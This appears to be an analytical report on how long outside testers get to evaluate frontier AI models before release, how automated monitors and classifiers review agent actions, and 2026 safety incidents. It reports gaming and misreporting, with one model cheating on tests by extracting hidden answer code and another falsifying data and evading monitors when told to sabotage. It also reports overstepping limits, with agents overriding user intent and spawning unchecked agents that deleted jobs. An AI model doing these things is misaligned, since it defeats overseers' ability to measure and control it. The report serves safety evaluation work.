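Testers evaluate a model for problems before its release, whereas monitoring begins once it is in use. Most of the evaluation periods that developers and outside testers have published since September 2024 lasted between three days and three weeks. Their lengths vary too much to show a steady decline. But a thorough test takes more work than it used to, so testers can establish less in the same time.

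### Days, staff, computing power and tests

Evaluation effort per release can mean days of access, hours of staff time, computing power or the number of tests, and some of these can rise while others fall. If ten testers get 20 days with one model and 30 testers get 10 days with the next, staff time rises from 200 to 300 person-days, but days of access fall by half. The extra testers help with work they can divide, such as trying thousands of harmful requests, but help much less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

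The same model can get a great deal of testing measured in computing time and very little measured in days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with Astra. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips. Fitting that much computing into three days would take about 2,800 such chips running non-stop.

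Counting tests is less informative, because a new test can be much better than the one it replaces. OpenAI used to run three tests for the most dangerous level of biological capability. It has retired two and added three, so it now runs four. More importantly, the new tests use unpublished laboratory results, so a model can't have learned the answers in training.

Evaluation effort can also fall relative to how much a model has improved. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 9.6% of these challenges, up from 5.4% for GPT-5.5. Ten weeks later, on a changed set of challenges, Astra solved 38% and Sol solved 15%. The gain was roughly 23 percentage points, compared with about 4 for Sol's launch. If Irregular had the same number of days to test each new model,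 it had less than a fifth as much time per point of improvement for Astra as for Sol.

This last ratio is useful only if someone can measure the improvement. METR (2026) estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

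### How long outside testers have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects statements from system cards and testers' reports about testers' access to models. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, with spot checks and corrections, so the list may contain errors. Most of the figures below come from the statements quoted in the post, and those for the second half of 2026 come from later documents. UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.

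| Model and release date | Outside testers | Time before release | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruiting began about seven months before; length of access not stated | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Recruited experts | About two and a half months, inferred from dates | OpenAI |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week | METR |
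| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | OpenAI; METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week | Stein and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Anthropic |
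| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | No access | Press reports |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | OpenAI |

Some of the apparent fall in access from months to days may come from a change in what the sources count. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o cover whole testing campaigns, and nobody has published how long each expert had. Most of the later figures cover one organisation's work.

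Following a single tester over time gives a fairer comparison. METR's time with new models rose from about a week in late 2024 and early 2025 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two. UK AISI's record seems closer to a decline, from 8 days with Opus 4.5 to 3 working days with Opus 4.6 and no access to Mythos 5.1. But its US counterpart, CAISI, had a one-week window for both Opus models. Overall, testing time since September 2024 has mostly varied without a clear trend.

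Anthropic withheld access to Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI altogether but gave it to similar US organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The article describes this as the first time UK AISI had no part in pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage calls the decision a "worrying precedent" and notes that UK AISI has more overall capacity than its US counterpart. One exclusion doesn't establish a policy, and UK AISI did test Astra at about the same time.

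### What the published figures leave out

Many outside tests have no published length, so the table could be unrepresentative in either direction. Developers might prefer to publish their longer testing windows, which would make access look better than it is. Testers may be more likely to mention a window when it was too short, which would make access look worse. For example, METR wrote that it had "only three weeks" with o3, and Apollo cited its limited window with Astra as a reason for caution.

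Developers also have some control over what testers publish. OpenAI reviews and approves outside assessments before publication, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). METR says this review did not change its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. Nothing suggests that OpenAI removed the length of the test from METR's report.

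Evaluators can have less time to test a model than the published access period suggests. Apollo received a first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch, but has indicated that it had less time than that for testing. It gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or defeat its safeguards.

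The length of an evaluation also doesn't show what testers had access to. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version with fewer restrictions, and access to its raw chain of thought. Testers might learn more in a week with that access than in a month with the public product.

A short test can still find a serious problem. UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which works across many kinds of forbidden request, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. An evaluation window therefore needs time for a second test after the developer responds to the first.

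### Complaints from testers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. According to City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, evaluators had been given six months to test GPT-4 but were now given days to test new models, sometimes less than a week. One tester called this "reckless". Some OpenAI researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, through automated tools and tests on nearly final models.

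METR's seven days with GPT-4.5 fit the Financial Times's account. But METR had at least two weeks with o3, which came out the same month as the article, and three weeks with GPT-5 that summer, so the account may be accurate for some testers but not all. The complaint about biological testing is also out of date, since Astra's system card reports eight current biological tests by OpenAI and further ones by SecureBio.

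The complaints had returned by July 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers reported far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios doesn't name them or give their dates, so nobody can check their accounts against the table. They also complained about usage limits, which a count of days doesn't capture. Several testers often share one capped connection to a model. If four organisations share a connection that allows 1,000 test runs a day, each gets 250, and a week of access equals less than two days of full use.

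Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short windows and limited access because companies give them access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side." A company might not invite back a tester who insists on another two weeks.

### The 20-day benchmark

Two documents from 2025 suggest allowing at least 20 business days for many evaluations. Appendix 3.4 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as miclchen quotes it, considers this "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods." AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, says this much time is often necessary for "substantially novel systems."

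No evaluation window in the table since September 2024 clearly reaches the benchmark of 20 business days, or four weeks. GPT-5 comes closest. METR received the first version exactly 20 business days before the release, but its evaluation took three weeks. Apollo had three days with Astra, less than a sixth of the benchmark.

However, "most" and "often" allow for tests that need less time, and AEF-1's sentence applies only to substantially novel systems. A minor update to a well-tested model might reasonably get a week. Astra would be hard to describe as a minor update, since it was the first model OpenAI judged to have reached its Critical level for cyber capability. But the sentence from the EU code concerns evaluation in general, so a developer might argue that four weeks of work by its own staff satisfied it, even if outsiders had three days.

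### Why each release costs more to test

Models can now work on a task for many hours, so a single test can use up much of a testing window. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. It produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the test version lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. This one result took 41 hours in total, more than half of a three-day window. Testers with enough computing power can run many attempts at once, but they can't learn from an attempt until it finishes. They also have longer transcripts to read afterwards.

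Tests can also become saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer shows which is better. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, notes that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which was released only in March 2026. In June, OpenAI reported GPT-5.6's results on ExploitBench, in which models try to turn known flaws in a browser's code engine into attacks. By September, Astra scored 100% on it, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried.

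Saturation matters most when a developer wants to show that a model is safe. A perfect score can establish that a model has a dangerous ability, but it doesn't show how far beyond the test that ability extends. To rule out a more dangerous ability, testers need a harder task that the model fails.

High scores can also come from remembering the answers. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. The next model may well have learned about those flaws, so OpenAI would need to collect new ones to test it.

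Replacing a test takes expensive human work. For one of OpenAI's biology tests, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used and devised three questions about each. Another 12 experts answered the questions to provide a comparison. OpenAI now thinks models may be close to saturating the test and is considering retiring it. In cybersecurity, the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder version of one popular test would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each flaw would lose much of its value once the software's maker fixed it.

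Evaluation costs more when models cheat, because testers have to find the cheating and decide what to do about it. METR found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, which are probably also among the most expensive to run.

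Test results are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high-effort setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing window, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. More runs of the same tests wouldn't help much, because they wouldn't show whether Astra behaves the same way outside a test. Apollo would need more realistic tests, which take time to build.

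Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This drop is hard to interpret, because Sol may have recognised fewer tests or may have recognised them without mentioning it.

Developers release models often. Between April and 22 September 2026, OpenAI published safety results for GPT-5.5, three GPT-5.6 models and three GPT-6 models. A team that tested these seven models one at a time, spending 20 business days on each, would need 140 business days, but the period had only about 125. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 within nine weeks. An organisation that tests models for both companies has to divide its staff between them or skip some releases.

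Release is also becoming a less useful deadline for evaluation. If a company's researchers use a model for six weeks before launch, a test in the final week comes too late to prevent harm the model has already done inside the company. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that public deployment is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests. A longer testing period before launch wouldn't solve that problem unless it started before internal use.

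### When less testing per release can be enough

The best argument against worrying about short evaluation windows is that developers now automate much of the work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitor checking for misbehaviour raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Less than three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI published the same kind of comparison for GPT-6 Sol, using 50,319 tasks. Once a company has built such a system, it can test each new model at a scale no human team could match.

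Automation helps less with problems that nobody has thought to look for, and the replays are still artificial. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% for the original work, which came from a mixture of models. The improvement over Sol remained when OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed this awareness. These results support OpenAI's claim that Astra misbehaves less than Sol in this kind of work, but they can't replace an outsider's judgement about what else to test.

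Developers can also reuse results from similar models. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could attack well-protected software and found that it fell short of the Critical level. It applied that conclusion to the smaller Terra and Luna models because they had scored lower on related tests. Testing all three in full would probably have added little. In September, OpenAI skipped the highest-level biological tests for GPT-6 Luna because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every lower-level test. In such cases, developers put less effort into evaluating each release but may get nearly as good evidence.

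This reasoning applies better to a model's capabilities than to its behaviour. In OpenAI's tests of realistic office work, without the usual instructions about when to ask for permission, Luna caused unintended harm in 19.7% of cases, Sol in 18.8% and Terra in 13.5%, even though Luna was the least capable of the three at hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the model did not advance the company's capability frontier, but its alignment risk, though very low, was higher than that of previous Sonnet models. A developer can therefore save time on capability tests for a weaker model, but still needs to test its behaviour.

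When a test is too expensive to repeat, outsiders can review the developer's method instead. OpenAI arranged such a review before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. It trained versions of the models to be as dangerous as it could make them, then spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors, and changed the final procedure on their advice. This makes good use of scarce experts, but because the developer still runs the tests, the assessors depend on the evidence it shares.

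Starting tests earlier would relieve some of the pressure before launch. Testers could develop their experiments on unfinished versions during training, then use the time before launch to check what had changed. OpenAI took a step in this direction with Astra by requiring alignment tests before its staff could use the model, followed by a period of restricted use. Some testing still has to happen at the end, because early results can go out of date. For example, METR spent its week with GPT-4.5 testing a checkpoint, a version saved before the model was final.

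Testing can continue after release, but any reassurance it provides then comes too late to inform the release decision. In 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original evidence alone. It agreed only because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own evaluations.

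## Can automated reviewers make up for scarce human ones?

Automated review can grow with a company's computing power, whereas human review depends on hiring. An AI reviewer can read every action and, unlike the people in Anthropic's tester study, doesn't get worse as a session goes on. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day by October 2025. Reviewing that many at ten minutes each would take about 2,000 people working full time.

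Automated reviewers would also have plenty to find. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed multi-agent runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study concludes that independent judges reading this evidence could have caught most of the failures. An AI model annotated the runs, so the percentages are approximate.

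### Two-stage review

Careful review of every action is expensive, so companies often run a cheap check on everything and a careful check only on what the cheap one flags. If the cheap check costs c₁ per case, the careful one costs c₂, and the cheap one flags a share f, the average cost per case is

c₁ + f × c₂

Suppose a careful check costs 100 times as much as a cheap one, and is run only on the 5% of cases that the cheap one flags. The average cost per case is then 6 times that of a cheap check, instead of 100 times. The cheap check can err toward flagging, since a false flag only leads to a second look. But harmful cases that the cheap check misses never get the careful check, so the two together can't catch more of them than the cheap check does alone.

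Claude Code's auto mode reviews an agent's actions in two stages. The first stage gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning, and Anthropic instructs it to err on the side of blocking. The second stage reads the same material and reasons before it decides. In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for both stages, measured on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents and 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions.

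| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases about 11% of the overreaching actions that the first stage caught. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic drew the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

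In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

### Harder cases

The classifier did far worse when outsiders tested it on vague requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because it lets agents edit files inside a project without a classifier check. Such edits made up 37% of the actions that changed anything. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 70% of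 the ones it should have stopped and wrongly blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to the different workloads. Their figure is a poor estimate for everyday coding, but it suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly people state what an agent may do.

A reviewer may also lack the information it needs. The command "make clean" usually deletes temporary files, but a project's settings determine what it deletes, which could include the source code. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each paired with a safe task that has the same request and command. They then tested a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, shows an AI reviewer what changed, and undoes the command if the reviewer objects.

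Without the report of what changed, the reviewer model let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, those rates fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. The report reduced both kinds of error, whereas a stricter threshold usually reduces one by increasing the other. On a related benchmark, it raised the cost per task only from $0.017 to $0.019. However, nobody can undo a message that has already left the isolated copy, and the tests included no attacker who tried to fool the system.

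### The comparison of flagged sessions

Over the following months, Anthropic improved the classifier with help from a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the ones that succeeded. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic. Anthropic had worked from some of those attacks, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. But on a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so the improvement seems to extend to new attacks. The 7% can't be compared with the earlier 17%, because Apollo's attacks were artificial and the 52 earlier cases were real.

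For ordinary use, the main evidence is the earlier comparison of serious unrequested harm, which appeared in 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged manual ones. The gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested. But both percentages depend on how many sessions Anthropic's safety system flagged, as well as how many involved such harm.

Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the system flagged all 63 in each mode. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, the share of flagged sessions that were seriously harmful would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. That could happen if auto-mode sessions ran longer and so contained more unusual but harmless behavior for the system to flag. If the system instead flagged harmless manual sessions more readily, auto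 mode would be safer than the comparison suggests.

The safety system that does the flagging may also miss the same kinds of action as the auto-mode classifier. Harmful actions that got past the classifier would then often go unflagged, which would make auto mode, but not manual sessions, look safer than it is. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

The result agrees with the tester study, so the direction of the effect is probably right. A stronger test would assign the mode at random, instead of letting users choose it, and examine a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not.

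### Why people remain the bottleneck

Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a week and its monitor sends every flag to a person. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, the week's false alarms number

10,000,000 × 0.004 = 40,000

At five minutes each, the monitor's false alarms take about 3,333 hours to review, which is a week of full-time work for about 83 people. If one action in 100,000 is harmful and the monitor misses 17% of those, it correctly flags 83 harmful actions. Each reviewer would therefore read about 480 false alarms a week to find one harmful action.

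If activity grew eightfold, the company would need about 670 reviewers, or a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.05%. With only ten reviewers for the original 40,000 alarms, a company could give each alarm 36 seconds. It could instead add another filter that discarded 95% of the false alarms, leaving 2,000, which four or five people could read. But if that filter also discarded 11% of the real cases, as auto mode's second stage did, people would see about 74 of the 100 harmful actions instead of 83. Raising the monitor's threshold also reduces false alarms but misses more harmful actions.

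OpenAI made that trade openly in its code reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that it would find somewhat fewer bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. They express the value of showing someone a possible bug as

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

where p is the chance that the finding is correct, S is the cost it would save, V is the cost of having a person check it, and F is the damage from a false alarm. The value is positive when p is greater than (V + F)/(S + F). Suppose V and F are both five minutes. A bug that would waste 20 minutes is worth reporting only if the reviewer is more than 40% sure. One that would cost 1,000 hours of work is worth reporting even if the chance is only 1 in 6,000.

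By this reasoning, a high threshold makes sense for minor bugs but not for severe harm. The 83 reviewers would spend about 40 hours for each real case they found, which is far too long to spend catching a clumsy edit but little time to spend catching the theft of a customer database.

Companies can avoid much of this work by sending refusals back to the agent. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent usually finds another way to proceed, and manual approval returns only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI has a similar system for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside a sandbox and need no approval. An AI reviewer checks the other 720 and refuses 7. The agent finds a safer alternative for 4 of those and asks the user about the other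 3.

At those rates, 10 million actions a week would interrupt people 3,000 times instead of 720,000. Automated review is a good way to prevent individual mistakes. But if the agent quietly changes course after a refusal, nobody may learn what it tried to do, so the company still needs people to look for patterns of misbehaviour.

An automated reviewer may escalate very few cases to people. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI's internal monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding-agent runs in about five months and escalated around 1,000 conversations. That is fewer than 50 a week, close to the number that Anthropic's staff read, and many came from OpenAI's own tests. Either serious misbehavior was rare or the monitor missed much of it. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI can't yet say with confidence how much its monitor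 misses in real traffic.

### What automated review costs

The best public evidence on how much computing automated reviewers need comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block conversations that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The first version increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7%, an estimate that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) based on the length of 1,000 randomly chosen exchanges with Claude. The next version adds only about 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

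*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. People tried to break each one, and the table counts the serious weaknesses they found.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on the user's message and the reply | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
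| One classifier reads both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A smaller classifier screens first | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe screens first | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Reading both sides of a conversation made the system harder to fool but required more compute. Newer models, better engineering and screening with a smaller classifier then reduced the compute sharply. The last design screens with a probe, which reuses calculations the main model has already made. In an example based on open models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the larger classifier. The paper's figures fit Anthropic's claim of roughly 1% extra compute, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%.

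The last design clearly beat the first on cost and probably on security too. But so few weaknesses were found that its lead over the two middle designs could be due to chance.

These savings may not carry over to monitoring agents. A probe can look for signs of a known subject, such as making nerve gas. But whether an agent has exceeded its authority depends on what the user asked for, often many steps earlier, so a monitor may need to read a long record and reason about it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says monitoring all external use of GPT-6 Astra with tools has "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. The nonprofit Partnership on AI warns that real-time monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

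A company can easily let monitoring grow with use if it adds 1% to computing costs, but if it costs as much as the agents themselves, someone will soon suggest reviewing only a sample of the agents' work. Anthropic has stopped charging many Claude Code subscribers for the classifier, which gives customers one less reason to avoid it but means Anthropic now pays for every extra check.

### Errors that reviewers share

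Adding a second AI reviewer helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. But if 8% of harmful actions get past every reviewer of that type, adding the second lowers the share missed only from 10% to about 8%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to give the same wrong answers, especially when they come from the same developer or share an underlying design. The overlap was also greater among more accurate models, so better monitors may not be more independent. Using a different kind of model doesn't always help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested cheaper, faster judges built for grading and found that language models repeated nearly all of the judges' confident errors.

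OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer use the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught more of the known bugs in code written by people than in code written by the model, as would be expected if the reviewer and writer shared errors. The gap was modest in practice, with authors changing their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of its comments on those written entirely by the AI.

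Still, some combinations do add protection. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe and classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. In early results from Apollo Research, simple combinations of monitors clearly improved detection, while more elaborate methods such as debate did no better. The reviewer that Wu and colleagues tested was independent in a different way, because it had evidence of what a command did as well as the command itself.

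People's mistakes aren't fully independent of AI reviewers' mistakes either. In Anthropic's tester study, people stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. A company therefore can't assume that a person at the end of the process will catch what its monitors let through.

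### Monitors weaker than the models they watch

Companies often use smaller or older models as monitors because they cost less. A more capable agent might then find ways of causing harm that its monitor doesn't recognise. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. It also controlled its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it.

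But a monitor doesn't need to match the agent in every respect. Finding a fault in finished work usually takes less effort than doing the work, and OpenAI's code reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. Developers can also limit the agent's influence on the monitor. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations before its classifier reads a session, so the agent can't use them to justify its actions. Astra evaded monitors mostly in tests where it was told to, and in OpenAI's other tests it was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules.

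These replies are more convincing when an agent makes mistakes than when it deliberately conceals what it is doing. Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach, but Trębacz and colleagues say it should not count as protection against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or act inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. A company could use its strongest model as the monitor, but if the agent is the same model, the two are more likely to make the same errors.

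### Human skill and checks on the monitor

Automated review could also weaken the human review that remains. Trębacz and colleagues call overreliance a serious risk, because a team may treat a clean automated review as proof that code is safe. They have seen fewer merged changes that needed bug fixes later, which suggests that the automated reviewer has helped overall so far, but this doesn't show whether people could still find the bugs without it. Someone who reads 480 false alarms for each real case also gets little practice at recognising real ones.

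The company needs those skills to find out whether the monitor works. A second AI model can check the first, but if the two share errors, their agreement proves little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) partly solves this by counting the contradictions that models share. If two models both accept a statement and its opposite, for example, each must be wrong at least once, even if nobody knows the right answer. The count therefore gives a minimum for their shared error. But if both models are wrong in a consistent way, they produce no contradiction to count.

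Planted attacks are a more direct test because the company knows which cases are harmful, but GovAI points out that they are informative only if they resemble real attacks. GovAI also wants companies to report how often human reviewers escalate the planted attacks they receive, since an alert achieves nothing if the reviewer dismisses it. In the 95 failed runs, something flagged a deviation 31% of the time, but no response removed the error that the deviation had caused.

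### When to replace a human reviewer

Whether automated review improves on human review depends on how good the human review was. Many Claude Code users had already given up most of theirs by turning off prompts or writing broad allow-rules. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of those rules, so its classifier checks commands that nobody was reviewing. Even with a miss rate well above 17%, the classifier would catch more than no review at all. Anthropic acknowledges that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action.

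An automated reviewer can bring the share of actions examined (s) close to 100%, but it improves oversight (s × d) only if that gain outweighs any drop in the detection rate (d) for the harms that matter most. If the reviewer can't tell a harmful command from a similar harmless one, or if a later filter discards its correct flags, the company examines more actions without stopping many more harmful ones.

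Suppose a company's reviewers carefully examine its 200 riskiest production changes each month and catch 95% of the harmful ones. If the company replaces the reviewers with a classifier that reads everything its agents do but misses 17% of what is harmful, coverage rises to 100%, but the share of harmful production changes that get through rises from 5% to 17%. The company would do better to keep its reviewers on those 200 changes and use the classifier for the millions of actions that nobody was checking.

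## Did thin oversight contribute to the incidents of 2026?

Thin oversight probably let some of the best-documented AI incidents disclosed in 2026 go on longer than they should have. But the main causes were wrong settings, unmonitored use and warnings that didn't lead anyone to stop a test. No published figure shows that an oversight ratio fell before these incidents.

For each of the four incidents below, it helps to ask whether the company would have found the problem sooner with twice as many reviewers and monitors and nothing else changed. If so, it had too little oversight capacity for its scale. If the extra reviewers would have had nothing to read, or the existing ones had already seen the problem, the cause was something else.

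### Classifiers that never ran

Anthropic uses contractors, supplied by outside companies, to talk to its models and give feedback. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking. The same setting stopped the system from logging flags, so reviewers received none.

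The classifiers covered none of the roughly 400,000 exchanges that went through each day, so doubling the number of reviewers would have changed nothing.

Even a tiny sample can reveal a check that is not running at all. One planted request for forbidden help would have gone through without being blocked or logged, and anyone looking for the flag would have noticed it was missing. For this reason, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, recommends regularly sending known violations through every filter.

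In its February risk assessment, Anthropic "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company has since raised its estimate of the risk in February from very low to low.

After learning of the error, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent over the eleven months. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, which is reassuring if Sonnet 5 missed few high-risk transcripts.

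Anthropic could respond quickly when it learned of a problem. In April 2026 the company learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had been using models they weren't supposed to have, and it cut off their access within 90 minutes. By then, the route they used had been open for several weeks.

Anthropic said the discovery had made it more likely that there were other, similar problems it didn't know about. The same report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes another check that had failed. Filters that should have kept certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of Anthropic's training data were misconfigured, and nobody noticed for several generations of models.

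### Agents that nobody was recording

The agents that deleted many computing jobs at Anthropic, mentioned earlier, were working for a single employee. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that this employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents, which ran without permission checks. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored the employee's AI use, and this exemption left the new agents unmonitored too.

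Outdated instructions and a gap in coverage together caused the incident. A larger monitoring budget would have helped only if Anthropic had spent some of it on this employee's traffic, and even then an offline monitor would have reviewed the deletion only after it happened. Anthropic says that blocking controls it has since introduced would very likely have kept the agents from skipping permission checks. Monitoring would still have been useful because it would have left a record of what the agent was trying to do.

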